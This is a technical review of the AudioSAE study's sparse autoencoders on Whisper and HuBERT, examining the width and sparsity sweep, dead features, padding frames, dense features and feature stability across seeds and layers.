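Training for 200,000 steps at 2,500 frames per step uses 500 million frames. At 50 frames a second, that is 10 million seconds, or about 2,778 hours of audio, consistent with the "just under 2800 hours" that Aparin and colleagues report.

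Without the scaling in step 1, frames with longer activations would have more influence on training. Suppose one activation has length 20 and another has length 5, and the SAE's error on each is 10% of its length. The squared errors are 4 and 0.25, so the first frame would have sixteen times the influence of the second. After scaling, both squared errors are 0.01. Scaling also makes errors comparable between layers, whose activations can differ a lot in length. But it removes the original length, so anyone who wants to put a reconstruction back into Whisper has to store that length and multiply by it.

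Aparin and colleagues describe a linear warm-up of "the sparsity coefficient" over the first 10,000 steps, but it is unclear what this means for BatchTopK training. A sparsity coefficient is the weight of a penalty, such as the one JumpReLU training uses, and BatchTopK training has no penalty. The phrase may be left over from the JumpReLU runs, or it may mean that k started high and decreased to 50. Starting with a high k would affect the number of dead features, because more features would have a chance to fire and so receive gradients before k fell.

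After training, the released code applies a learned threshold to each feature value instead of the rule in step 2. About 50 features are then active per frame, but the number varies with the clip and the layer. The average of 50 was measured on a mixture that is nearly half music, so it may be different for clean speech. Users who need exactly k features per frame on average can apply the batch rule through an option in the code.

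### The sweep over width and k

Aparin and colleagues first compared JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK as sparsity rules. BatchTopK did slightly better on reconstruction and sparsity, and they used it from then on. They call this a preliminary analysis and give no figures for it, so it is weak evidence for choosing between the three. The result matches what Bussmann and colleagues found on GPT-2 small, where BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK.

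AudioSAE trained BatchTopK dictionaries on every layer, with expansion factors of 8 and 32 and k set to 25, 50, 75, 100 and 200. For a model with 768-dimensional activations, these expansion factors give 6,144 and 24,576 features. Ten settings for each of twelve layers make 120 dictionaries per model.

The following table shows how often the average feature fires in each setting. The average firing rate is k divided by the number of features. Multiplying it by the 2,500 frames in a batch gives the number of times the average feature fires per training step.

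| k | Firing rate, 6,144 features | Firing rate, 24,576 features | Firings per step, 6,144 features | Firings per step, 24,576 features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.41% | 0.10% | 10.2 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 0.81% | 0.20% | 20.3 | 5.1 |
| 75 | 1.22% | 0.31% | 30.5 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 1.63% | 0.41% | 40.7 | 10.2 |
| 200 | 3.26% | 0.81% | 81.4 | 20.3 |

Raising k lowered the reconstruction error, as it should if training works, since more active features can reconstruct an activation at least as well. Quadrupling the width made little difference, and for HuBERT at low k the narrower dictionary had the lower error.

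This is surprising because a wider dictionary has more directions to choose from and should fit each frame more closely with the same 50 active features. In Gao and colleagues' language-model dictionaries, error fell steadily as they added features. There are at least three possible explanations. First, both widths trained for 200,000 steps, and each feature in the wider dictionary fired a quarter as often, so it received a quarter of the training signal and may not have converged. Second, many of the additional features died, so the usable width grew by much less than a factor of four. Third, the encoders may have fewer distinct things to represent per 20-millisecond frame than a language model has per token, in which case 6,144 features are already enough.

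The first two explanations concern the training and the third concerns speech encoders. The sweep can't separate them, because it didn't vary the number of steps and used no remedy for dead features. A run at 32x with four times as many steps would test the first, and a run with the auxiliary loss would test the second. Until someone does these runs, the result supports choosing 8x under this recipe, but it isn't evidence that wide dictionaries are useless for speech.

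Aparin and colleagues chose an 8x dictionary and k = 50 as the best compromise between error, sparsity, memory and the number of inactive features. The 8x width is easy to defend, since a 32x dictionary for Whisper small reconstructs about as well but has 37.7 million weights instead of 9.4 million. The choice of k = 50 is more a matter of judgment, because the error falls smoothly as k rises and they don't say what error they considered acceptable. At k = 50, each frame uses 0.8% of the dictionary, and the number of active features is about a fifteenth of the activation's 768 dimensions.

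### How many features survive

During the sweep, Aparin and colleagues also recorded the proportion of features that fired at least once during a set number of steps. This proportion was lower at 32x than at 8x, but the number of features that fired was still larger at 32x. The proportion was only weakly related to the reconstruction error.

The first two findings are compatible. At k = 50, each training step has 125,000 activations to distribute among the features, whatever the width. With 24,576 features, more are never selected and stay dead, but more also start out with a useful direction. As an invented example, if 80% of 6,144 features survived, 4,915 would be working, and if 30% of 24,576 survived, 7,373 would be. Four times the width would then give one and a half times as many working features.

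AudioSAE plots the number of alive features, but its text states only that this number stays at least twice the activation dimension, or at least 1,536 for Whisper small and HuBERT base. This bound is loose because it would still hold if three quarters of an 8x dictionary, or fifteen sixteenths of a 32x dictionary, were dead.

Another experiment in the paper gives tighter bounds on the number of dead features at the chosen setting. To see how stable the features are, Aparin and colleagues compared each finished dictionary with a copy saved after 100,000 steps. They counted a feature as matched if, for some feature in the other dictionary, the frames where both fired were more than half of the frames where either did. A feature that never fires can't match anything, so at least as many features are alive as have a match. On 500 LibriSpeech recordings, 5,049 of HuBERT's 6,144 features at layer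 10 had a match (82%), as did 4,650 of Whisper small's at layer 12 (76%). These layers don't have a serious problem with dead features.

At HuBERT's first layer, the highest number of matching features on any of the three test collections was 1,672, or 27%. The other 73% were not necessarily dead, because a feature that changed direction in the second half of training also fails to match. The share of live features in the early layers could therefore be anywhere from 27% to 100%.

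The weak relation between survival and error makes sense, since a dead feature adds nothing to any reconstruction. The error depends on how good the surviving features are, and a low survival rate mainly shows that some of the memory was wasted. Aparin and colleagues similarly treat a low rate as a sign of a poor balance between size and quality. But if the auxiliary loss had revived a dead feature, it might have learned a sound that the surviving features reconstruct badly, and a correlation like this can't measure that missed improvement.

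### Counts that depend on the definition

Aparin and colleagues define an alive feature as one that fires at least once during N steps, but they don't give N. The choice of N can greatly affect how many features for rare sounds are counted as dead. For example, a feature might respond to a sound that occurs at random times, on average once in ten hours of audio. There is a 57% chance that the sound doesn't occur in a window of one million frames (5.6 hours), which would make the feature look dead. With ten million frames, the number Gao and colleagues used, the chance is 0.4%.

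Other papers use different kinds of rules. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) tracks features as they appear and die during the training of a language model, and counts a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5% of the samples. Applied to speech frames, that rule would require a feature to be active for an average of at least 18 seconds per hour of audio. A feature for sneezing would fail this test in almost any corpus, although it would be alive by the definition in *AudioSAE* and might be one of the more interesting features in the dictionary.

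*Beyond SAEs* (2026), which trains dictionaries on the image encoder DINOv2, reports these counts more clearly. It lists the number of dead and duplicated features next to the reconstruction error for every combination of three widths and three sparsity levels. In one setting with 32 active features, its TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries both explained 96% of the variance and had no dead features, so training on encoder activations evidently does not always produce them.

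In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary of 4,096 features, 32 of them active per token, with the auxiliary loss and found no dead features over a million tokens. The average feature fires on 0.78% of tokens, almost the same rate as in the chosen *AudioSAE* dictionaries, so a higher firing rate can't explain the lack of dead features. The auxiliary loss is the obvious candidate, but the model and the audio are different too, and the dictionary is only 3.2 times as wide as the activation.

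The starting point of training may also matter. Du and colleagues subtract a learned vector from each activation before the SAE's encoder sees it. The equations in *AudioSAE* have no such step, which is a problem if the activations share a large constant part. For example, if every activation is close to (10, 0) and only the second number varies, between −1 and 1, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has a value between 5.2 and 6.8 and fires on every frame. A feature with direction (−0.6, 0.8) has a value between −6.8 and −5.2 and never fires. Only a feature nearly perpendicular to the constant part, such as (0, 1), fires on some frames and not others. Random initial directions would produce many features of the first two kinds, and scaling the activations to length one wouldn't help, because it keeps their direction. Whether this happened in *AudioSAE* is unknown, but counting the features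 that fire on the first few batches would be an easy way to check.

### Why EnCodec dropped out

Aparin and colleagues also trained an SAE on the last encoder layer of EnCodec, a neural audio codec. EnCodec compresses sound and then restores it, and its encoder doesn't learn to recognise words or speakers. They found about as many alive features as the activation has dimensions. They took this as a sign that the SAE hadn't learned a sparse enough representation, and left EnCodec out of the rest of the study.

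An SAE is useful if it finds more features than the activations have dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. Any activation with d dimensions can be rebuilt from d directions, using one direction per dimension or any rotation of these, but this is only a change of coordinates. If only d features are alive, the SAE has shown no sign of superposition, and with an expansion factor of 8, about seven in eight features are dead.

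That could happen because EnCodec's activations represent no more than d concepts. A codec has to preserve the waveform, and its designers have no reason to make it pack extra concepts into the same vector. But the result could also come from the training. Aparin and colleagues don't report the width or k for this run. If k was 50, as elsewhere, it may have been far too high, since 50 active features is 39% of EnCodec's 128 dimensions, compared with 6.5% for Whisper small. An SAE that can use so many features at once is under little pressure to find sparse ones, as with the LessWrong author's dictionary for Whisper tiny. And since the recipe had no auxiliary loss, features that died early had no way to recover.

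AudioSAE dropped EnCodec and kept Whisper and HuBERT, but the gap between them is also smaller than it sounds. EnCodec had about one alive feature per dimension, while Whisper and HuBERT are guaranteed at least two. Training on EnCodec with a smaller k and the auxiliary loss would show whether codec activations are a problem for sparse autoencoders in general or only for this training setup.

### Criteria that the sweep left out

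Aparin and colleagues chose the width and sparsity using reconstruction error, L0 and the share of alive features, none of which involves the transcript. They later ran Whisper small on reconstructed activations and measured the word error rate, but only with the dictionary they had already chosen. The paper therefore doesn't show whether k = 25 would have been enough to keep the transcript intact, or whether 32x would have kept it better than 8x despite the similar squared error.

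AudioSAE could have measured word error rate for the Whisper models with little extra work, by transcribing a few hours of speech with each candidate SAE in place. This would also have provided a limit on acceptable error, which the choice of k lacks. For example, one could take the smallest k that keeps the word error rate within half a percentage point of the original. HuBERT doesn't produce transcripts, so it would need another test, such as how well it still predicts its masked frames.

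Average squared error is an especially indirect guide here because of the training mixture. If Aparin and colleagues measured the error on the same mixture, about 60% of the data was music and other sounds. A dictionary could then lower its average error by reconstructing guitars more closely, even if its reconstruction of consonants got slightly worse. That may be acceptable for a study of sound in general, but not for a study of transcription. Reporting the error separately for speech would have shown whether this happened.

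The sweep also doesn't compare how interpretable the features are at different widths. Results from Du and colleagues suggest that this could have mattered. Their dictionary with 10,240 features had lower reconstruction error than the one with 4,096, but its emotion features had split into narrower ones that were harder to interpret, so they kept the smaller dictionary. Aparin and colleagues themselves cite a benchmark of more than 200 SAEs for language models, in which a better balance of error and sparsity didn't always lead to better results on practical tasks.

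Two widths are too few to show a trend. If 8x is about as good as 32x, then 4x might be about as good as 8x, but the sweep tested no width below 8x. The released code includes a function that lists the features that never fire on a given set of recordings, so anyone can count the dead features in the 112 released dictionaries under their own definition. The release does not include the 32x dictionaries or those with other values of k, so checking the sweep would mean training them again.

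## A short recording in Whisper's 30-second window: padding, silence and features that fire on most frames

Whisper's *pad_or_trim* function pads any recording shorter than 30 seconds with zeros before the encoder runs. For a 12-second utterance, it adds 288,000 zeros to 192,000 samples of sound. Each layer then produces 1,500 frames, of which 600 cover the utterance and 900, or 60%, are padding. *Analysis of Whisper-Tiny Using Sparse Autoencoders*, the LessWrong post on gender and accent, includes a 14.53-second clip that enters Whisper tiny as 3,000 spectrogram columns, so about 773 of its 1,500 encoder frames are padding.

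Anyone who trains an SAE on Whisper has to decide what to do with these frames. The decision affects what the dictionary learns, how many features each speech frame gets and which features appear to fire all the time.

### Padding in the loss

Suppose every recording lasts 12 seconds and the buffer stores all 1,500 frames of each window. A batch of 2,500 activations then holds about 1,500 padding frames and 1,000 frames of sound. The loss is an average over frames, so padding has 60% of the weight. A run of 500 million activations, the length used for *AudioSAE*, would cover about 1,100 hours of sound, compared with 2,778 hours without padding.

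Padding frames probably resemble one another, so an SAE should learn to reconstruct them early. They then make up a smaller share of the loss than of the frames. If 60% of frames are padding, and the error is 0.02 on those and 0.10 on frames of sound, padding supplies 23% of the loss. But it also lowers the average error to 0.052, about half the error on sound, so the average makes the SAE look better on speech than it is.

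Explained variance can mislead even more. In an invented example, each activation is a single number, which is 0 for every padding frame, 9 for half the speech frames and 11 for the other half. With 60% padding, the mean is 4 and the variance is 24.4. An SAE that outputs 0 for padding and 10 for all speech has an average squared error of 0.4, so it explains 98% of the variance across all frames but none of the variance among speech frames.

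Padding also increases the share of training frames that come from collections of short recordings. FSD50K, one of the sound-event collections used in *AudioSAE*, has 51,197 clips totaling 108 hours, an average of 7.6 seconds per clip. Padded to 30 seconds each, the clips would take up 427 hours, about three quarters of it padding. A four-minute song fills eight windows and needs no padding.

### Trimming, masking and subsampling

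Trimming means storing only the frames that cover the recording. The number of frames to keep is the sample count divided by 320, which is 600 for the 12-second utterance. Whisper still processes the full window, so the stored activations are the ones it normally computes. The convolutions mix a few milliseconds of speech into the first padding frame, which makes the cut slightly inexact, but one frame in 600 hardly matters.

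Masking keeps the padding frames in the batch and multiplies their error by zero. With TopK, this has almost the same effect as trimming, except that a batch of 2,500 frames has only 1,000 useful ones. With BatchTopK, the mask must also apply before BatchTopK selects the largest feature values. Otherwise the padding frames still affect how many features the speech frames get.

Neither method removes the silence inside a recording. To reduce it, one can find quiet stretches by their loudness and keep only some of their frames. Consonants such as "p" and "t" include a brief silence while the mouth is closed, but dropping frames only from silences longer than about a fifth of a second would avoid most of these.

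The table shows the effect on the 12-second utterance if two of its seconds are silent.

| Rule | Speech frames | Silent frames | Padding frames | Share of speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 500 | 100 | 900 | 33% |
| Trim to the true length | 500 | 100 | 0 | 83% |
| Trim and keep a quarter of the silence | 500 | 25 | 0 | 95% |
| Keep a quarter of the silence and a tenth of the padding | 500 | 25 | 90 | 81% |

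The last row makes sense for anyone who plans to run Whisper on the SAE's reconstructions, because the later layers and the text decoder receive all 1,500 frames. An SAE trained without padding may reconstruct the 900 padding frames badly. The alternative is to train without padding and keep the original activations for them, but the test then covers only part of the decoder's input.

### Why padding frames are not blank

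Some speech models use a mask to keep attention away from padding. Whisper's attention function, which Sadov quotes in his post, can't do this separately for each recording in a batch, for example when one ends at frame 600 and another at frame 1,100. The faster version of the function checks only whether it was given a mask and ignores the mask's values. If it was given one, it stops each position from reading later positions, as a text decoder requires. The slower version adds the same mask values to every recording.

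Padding frames therefore take part in attention like any others, and information can pass between them and speech frames in both directions. Whisper also adds a different fixed vector at each position in the window before the first transformer layer, so even 30 seconds of zeros gives that layer 1,500 different inputs.

It is uncertain how much information about the speech spreads into the padding. *Analysis of Whisper-Tiny Using Sparse Autoencoders* describes the first attention head of each encoder layer. In the first three layers, each position attends mostly to its neighbours. In the last layer, attention concentrates on the early part of the window, with vertical stripes that suggest many positions attend to the same few. A padding frame near the end of the window might therefore hold information about a sentence that ended much earlier. But this evidence comes from one head per layer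 on one example, and the chatbot Claude wrote the description, which the author then checked. A better test would be to train a classifier on padding frames alone and see whether it can distinguish speakers or words.

HuBERT has no fixed window, so it needs padding only when it processes recordings of different lengths together. The example in the released AudioSAE code runs HuBERT on one recording at a time and needs no padding.

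### Scaling and the weight of quiet frames

Scaling every activation to length one stops long activations from counting more in the loss, so quiet frames gain weight. If padding frames are a quarter as long as speech frames and the SAE's relative error is the same on both, the 900 padding frames account for 9% of the total error before scaling and 60% after. Quiet frames inside a recording gain weight in the same way, so trimming the padding doesn't remove the effect.

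Padding frames may not have smaller activation norms than speech frames in every layer. Where their norms are larger, scaling reduces their influence. Measuring the average norm of speech, silence and padding frames in each layer is a quick way to check.

The effect also depends on scaling each frame separately. Aparin and colleagues write that they normalise activations "to unit norm", which could also mean dividing a whole layer by one constant so that the average length is about one. Padding would then keep its 9% in the example. Two details favour the constant. The released example passes HuBERT's activations to the SAE with no visible scaling step, although a function it calls may do the scaling. Some music features in Whisper also have average values of about 3 to 6, which is hard to reconcile with activations of length one unless the decoder directions are much shorter than one.

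### One budget for the whole batch

With TopK at k = 50, 45,000 of the 75,000 active values in a window with 900 padding frames are on padding. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also applies TopK to codec frames.

With BatchTopK, padding and speech frames share the 125,000 active values in a batch. If the 1,500 padding frames use only five each, 117,500 are left for the 1,000 frames of sound, or about 117 per frame on average. If the padding were trimmed, those frames would average 50. Two papers could therefore both report k = 50 while one SAE uses more than twice as many features per speech frame as the other.

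Padding frames use few features only once the dictionary has a direction that fits them. For an activation of length one, a single feature with a value of 0.95 along the right direction leaves a squared error of less than 0.1. Any further features have small values, so larger ones from speech frames are selected instead. Quiet frames with faint room noise may need many features, especially after scaling, which would leave fewer for speech.

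In their paper on Whisper's hallucinations, Aparin and colleagues write that k = 50 makes exactly 50 features active in each frame, but the released code uses a learned threshold, so the number varies from frame to frame. Reporting L0 separately for speech, silence and padding would show how many features are active in each kind of frame.

### What the studies disclose

The AudioSAE paper doesn't mention trimming or padding, and its training code is unreleased, so readers can't check whether the training data included padding. The documentation for *FREUD*, Sadov's toolkit, explains how to collect activations and limit the number of files, but lists no step that removes padding.

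In AudioSAE, Aparin and colleagues compared features between dictionaries using 500 LibriSpeech recordings with a total of 749,450 frames. That averages 1,498.9 frames per recording, or almost exactly 30 seconds, although most LibriSpeech recordings last less than 20 seconds. HuBERT's convolutions produce 1,499 frames from a 30-second input, one fewer than Whisper, so the count would fit 30-second inputs to both models.

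This arithmetic doesn't show that the comparison counted padding, because Aparin and colleagues may have joined several utterances to fill each window. The frame counts for their other two test sets don't fit uniform padding. The 500 FSD50K clips have 74,700 frames and the 500 pieces of music have 86,220, which is about 149 and 172 frames per recording, or around three seconds.

If the LibriSpeech count did include padding, it would affect only pairs in which at least one feature fires on padding, because frames where neither fires don't enter the overlap. For example, two features might both fire on the same 450,000 padding frames and each fire on 60,000 speech frames, with no speech frame in common. Their overlap would be 450,000 / 570,000, or 79%, well above the 50% needed for a match. Repeating the comparison on trimmed frames would show how many such pairs there are.

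In the hallucination paper, Aparin and colleagues average Whisper's raw activations over all time steps. If they didn't trim the padding, it would get 60% of the weight for a 12-second clip and 80% for a six-second clip, and a classifier could learn to recognise a recording's length instead of its content. For SAE features, they average only the non-zero values, so padding frames where a feature is zero don't lower its average. But a feature that fires once with a value of 2 then gets the same average as one that fires with that value on all 600 frames of a 12-second clip.

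### Two ways to count how often a feature fires

AudioSAE reports firing rates per frame and per recording. In its plots for layers 6 and 7 of both models, most features fire on fewer than 10% of frames, and the highest frame-level rates are usually no more than about 50%. Recording-level rates range from 0 to 100%, so some features fire at least once in every recording.

The recording-level rate depends heavily on recording length. The average feature fires on 0.81% of frames. Suppose it fires in runs of five frames. A 12-second clip has 120 slots of that length, so the chance of at least one run is 1 − 0.9919¹²⁰, or 62%. The chance is 22% in a three-second clip and nearly 100% in a four-minute song.

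Differences in recording length can distort comparisons between kinds of audio. Aparin and colleagues assign a feature to speech, music or other sounds if its recording-level rate is at least 30 percentage points higher there than elsewhere. A feature with the same frame-level rate in all three could be assigned to music just because the music recordings are longer. Cutting all recordings to the same length would prevent this.

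Padding also affects the frame-level rates. Here a feature's rate in one domain must exceed its rate in the others by at least 4 percentage points. A feature that fires on 8% of speech frames and nowhere else passes, but if 60% of the counted frames are padding, its rate falls to 3.2% and it fails.

The plots are weak evidence that these statistics excluded padding. A feature that marked all padding would fire on about 75% of the frames in padded FSD50K clips, well above the plots' usual maximum of 50%. But the plots could look the same with padding included if several features divided it between them or the SAE's bias represented it.

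Firing rates are uneven even without padding. For an experiment on brain recordings, Aparin and colleagues selected 1,000 features from HuBERT's last layer that fired at least once per second on average. With 50 features active in each of 50 frames per second, the 6,144 features fire about 2,500 times per second in total. The selected features, about 16% of the total, therefore account for at least 40% of the firings.

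### Silence and the start of speech

Sadov doesn't report how often the silence and start-of-speech features in his large-v3 dictionary fire, but their descriptions imply very different rates. If the 12-second utterance starts with half a second of silence, a feature for that silence fires on 25 of its 600 frames, or 4%. A start-of-speech feature active for two frames fires on 0.3%. Both would still fire at least once in nearly every recording of this kind.

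AudioSAE reports similar features in layer 11 of HuBERT, where feature 3249 marks the beginning of speech and feature 3081 the end. Aparin and colleagues found them by averaging one-second stretches of the spectrogram around the frames where a feature fires. If most of the energy in the average is right of centre, the feature fires just before or at the start of speech. Because HuBERT adds no padding to a single recording, such boundary features can't all result from Whisper's 30-second window.

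None of these features has to fire on a large share of frames. The more difficult cases are features that fire on a tenth or a half of all frames and have no obvious meaning when you listen to the audio that activates them.

### What high-frequency features could be

Researchers have studied such features mainly in language models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, which fire on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the directions of all dense features in an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had far fewer dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, the dense features remained. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense features either.

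These results make it unlikely that high-frequency features are accidents of training, at least in language models. But a constant offset or a direction that marks padding is also a real part of the activations, and removing it would make its feature disappear too, so repeating the experiment on Whisper wouldn't show whether a feature represents anything about the sound.

Sun and colleagues also found that many high-frequency features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions, which together represent a single quantity. For each pair of features, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder directions by that of the decoder directions, and they scored each feature by its highest product with any other feature. Encoder and decoder similarities of −0.97 and −0.95, for example, give a product of 0.92. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, in both TopK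 and JumpReLU dictionaries.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, attributes such pairs to the L1 penalty, using a simplified model in which the data vary along a single line. Suppose a quantity takes the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 equally often. A single feature representing it directly has an average activation of 2. With the SAE's bias at 2, one feature can represent the values above 2 and an opposite feature those below, and their combined average activation is 1.2. The L1 penalty is lowest when the bias equals the median, so a quantity that is zero more than half the time keeps a bias of zero and a single feature.

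This could explain why frame-level rates in AudioSAE rarely exceed 50%, but neither paper makes that connection. AudioSAE's dictionaries also use BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features, not the sum of their values. In the example, the pair is active just as often as the single feature, on 80% of frames, so splitting the feature doesn't reduce the count that BatchTopK limits.

For an on-off property such as padding, both rules favour a feature that fires on the less common state. If padding makes up 60% of the frames, a padding feature has to fire on all of that 60%. The autoencoder can instead put the typical padding activation into the bias and use a feature to mark the other 40%. Trimming the padding from the data would remove the reason for that feature.

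The SAE might not keep even that one feature. According to Dorrell, an optimal feature never turns on only while another is active. A "th" feature fires only during speech, so an ideal dictionary wouldn't have both this feature and a general one that is active throughout speech. Instead, the directions for "th" and every other speech sound would each absorb the difference between speech and padding. No feature would then have a high firing rate, even though padding had altered most of the dictionary. This result comes from an idealised L1 model, so it may not hold in Whisper and would need to be checked there.

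### Sound, position or constant

A feature that fires on most Whisper frames could follow something common in the sound, such as voicing or background noise. It could also follow position in the window, or represent a constant that the autoencoder's bias should have captured.

Sun and colleagues looked for position features by computing the rank correlation between the activation's component along a feature's direction and the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They classed a feature as tracking position if the absolute correlation exceeded 0.4. For Whisper, the natural distances would be from the start of the window, the start of speech and the end of the recording. If speech starts almost immediately in all the clips, the first two distances are nearly identical, and a correlation can't separate them.

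Moving the utterance within the window can distinguish features that respond to speech, padding or position. Adding three seconds of zeros before a 12-second recording shifts the speech by 150 frames and leaves 750 padding frames after it. A feature for the start of speech should fire 150 frames later, while a feature for the first frames of the window should still fire there. A padding feature should fire on both sides of the speech, and a feature for the late part of the window should fire only at the end.

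| Test | Follows the sound | Follows position | Stands in for a constant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add 3 seconds of zeros before the speech | Firing moves 150 frames later | Firing stays at the same frame numbers | Firing stays frequent throughout |
| Set the feature to its average value on every frame | Reconstruction gets worse | Reconstruction gets worse | Little changes |
| Subtract the mean activation and retrain | A similar feature should return | A similar feature should return | The feature should disappear |

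The second test should also measure the effect on the transcript, because a feature can affect the output without having a recognisable meaning. In layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found that 40% of the high-frequency features lay largely along directions that the model's output layer maps almost to zero. Their firing patterns were hard to interpret, but removing some of them clearly changed how certain the model was about the next token.

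To find out whether padding causes a feature, one can train two dictionaries on the same layer and recordings, one on all 1,500 frames and one with the padding frames removed. They should be compared only on speech frames, so that features can't match just because they agree on padding. With BatchTopK, k should also be chosen separately for each dictionary so that both have the same average number of active features per speech frame. Otherwise the dictionary trained with padding would have more, and any differences could come from either the padding or the larger number of active features.

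## AudioSAE layer by layer: which encoder layer to read

A dictionary trained on one encoder layer describes only that layer, so anyone studying Whisper or HuBERT with an SAE has to choose which layer to read. Aparin and colleagues trained all their dictionaries with the same recipe, which let them compare layers. For layers 1, 4, 7, 10 and 12 of HuBERT base and Whisper small, they counted how many features reappear elsewhere, for example in a dictionary trained from a different random start. A feature that appears in only one training run may reflect that run's starting point more than the encoder.

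### Matching features by when they fire

Two dictionaries for the same layer list their features in different orders, so feature 85 in one does not correspond to feature 85 in the other. Aparin and colleagues therefore match features by the frames on which they fire. For each pair, they compute the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of frames where both features fire divided by the number where at least one does. A pair matches if its IoU exceeds 0.5. The coverage of dictionary A by dictionary B is the number of features in A that have at least one match in B.

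In an invented example with ten frames, dictionaries A and B each have three features. The features in B fire on frames 3 to 5, frames 6 and 7, and frames 8 and 9.

| Feature in A | Frames where it fires | Best candidate in B | Frames where either fires | IoU | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | B1 (3, 4, 5) | 4 | 3/4 = 0.75 | yes |
| A2 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | B2 (6, 7) | 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | no |
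| A3 | none | none | – | 0 | no |

Coverage is 1 out of 3. A3 is dead and can't match anything. A2 has no match because dictionary B splits the same sound between B2 and B3, and neither overlaps enough with A2. A split feature like A2 counts as lost even though dictionary B contains the same information.

The threshold is hard to meet in speech because a phone lasts only four or five frames. If two features each fire for five frames per vowel but one starts a frame later, the IoU is 4/6, or 0.67. If it starts two frames later, the IoU is 3/7, or 0.43, and the match fails. A feature also can't match one that fires twice as often, even if the second fires every time the first does.

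Two unrelated features are unlikely to match by chance. If each fires on a share p of the frames, their expected IoU is p / (2 − p), which exceeds 0.5 only if p is above two thirds. The average feature in these dictionaries fires on 0.81% of frames, which gives an expected IoU of 0.004.

### A second training run of HuBERT

To test stability, Aparin and colleagues trained a second HuBERT dictionary for each of the five layers, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They ran both dictionaries on 500 recordings from each of LibriSpeech, FSD50K (sound events) and MTG-Jamendo (music). The percentages below are shares of all 6,144 features.

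| HuBERT layer | Matched on LibriSpeech | Share | Share on FSD50K | Share on MTG-Jamendo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 419 | 7% | 7% | 6% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% | 37% | 41% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% | 44% | 55% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% | 30% | 37% |

Aparin and colleagues write in their abstract that over 50% of the features remain consistent across random seeds, but this is true only of layers 10 and 12 for speech, only of layer 10 for music, and of none of the reported layers for sound events. They give no two-seed counts for Whisper, so the claim only indirectly supports Reid and Sadov's report of hearing phonemes in Whisper's activations.

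Dead features lower these shares, and so do live features that don't fire on the test recordings. Comparing against a copy saved halfway through training helps separate these two effects from real instability. At layer 1, 1,532 features match the halfway copy on LibriSpeech, so at least that many fire there. Even if no others fired, the 419 features that recur would be only 27% of the features that fired. The same calculation gives 70% to 85% for layer 10 and 51% to 73% for layer 12. Dead features can therefore explain part of the gap between layers, but not the poor result at layer 1.

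For Whisper, the only evidence on stability is the comparison with the halfway copy. On LibriSpeech, 21% of features match that copy at layer 1, 32% at layer 4, 26% at layer 7, 61% at layer 10 and 76% at layer 12. In HuBERT, fewer features matched the second seed than matched the halfway copy, at every layer and on every test set. If the same is true of Whisper, its two-seed coverage on speech is below a third in the first seven layers. The last layer may be more stable in Whisper than in HuBERT, because Whisper's share of matching features rises between layers 10 and 12, while HuBERT's falls from 82% to 71%.

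### What seed tests on language models add

Language-model dictionaries vary just as widely between seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained a dictionary of 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features recurred with a different seed. TopK dictionaries were less stable than those trained with an L1 penalty, even at the same sparsity.

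In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied k on Pythia-70m, a small language model with 512 numbers per activation. They matched features by the angle between their decoder directions and counted a feature as stable if it recurred in two further runs. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and 3.4% at k = 256. Matched pairs also tended to fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90 at k = 64 and k = 128, so matching by direction or by firing probably picks out similar pairs.

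The collapse at k = 256 occurred with half as many active features as dimensions. Aparin and colleagues use a much lower ratio, with 50 active features for 768 dimensions. Training length is a likelier problem for the early layers. Of the features that Lim and colleagues could class as stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. In HuBERT's first layer, three quarters of the features don't match the halfway copy, so a longer run might raise the coverage there.

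A second dictionary can also have low coverage without having missed anything. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region into different directions. Similarly, one can fully describe a position on a map by how far north and east it is, or by how far northeast and southeast.

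In GPT-2, removing the unstable features from the reconstruction also did much less damage than removing a quarter as many stable ones, which fire more than twice as often. If the same holds for speech, the 419 recurring features in HuBERT's first layer could account for a large part of its reconstruction. Nobody has published this removal test for a speech encoder.

### Duplicates, neighbouring layers and the two encoders

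Aparin and colleagues applied the same IoU rule within a single dictionary and called two features duplicates if they fire on mostly the same frames. They also compared each of the five layers with the next one on their list, and HuBERT's dictionary with Whisper's. The table gives the LibriSpeech counts.

| Layer | Duplicates, HuBERT | Duplicates, Whisper | Matched in the next listed layer, HuBERT | Matched in the next listed layer, Whisper | HuBERT features matched in Whisper |
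| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 | 793 | 92 | 921 | 50 |
| 4 | 47 | 755 | 258 | 1,296 | 95 |
| 7 | 102 | 787 | 453 | 634 | 65 |
| 10 | 352 | 221 | 1,466 | 2,692 | 125 |
| 12 | 219 | 230 | – | – | 180 |

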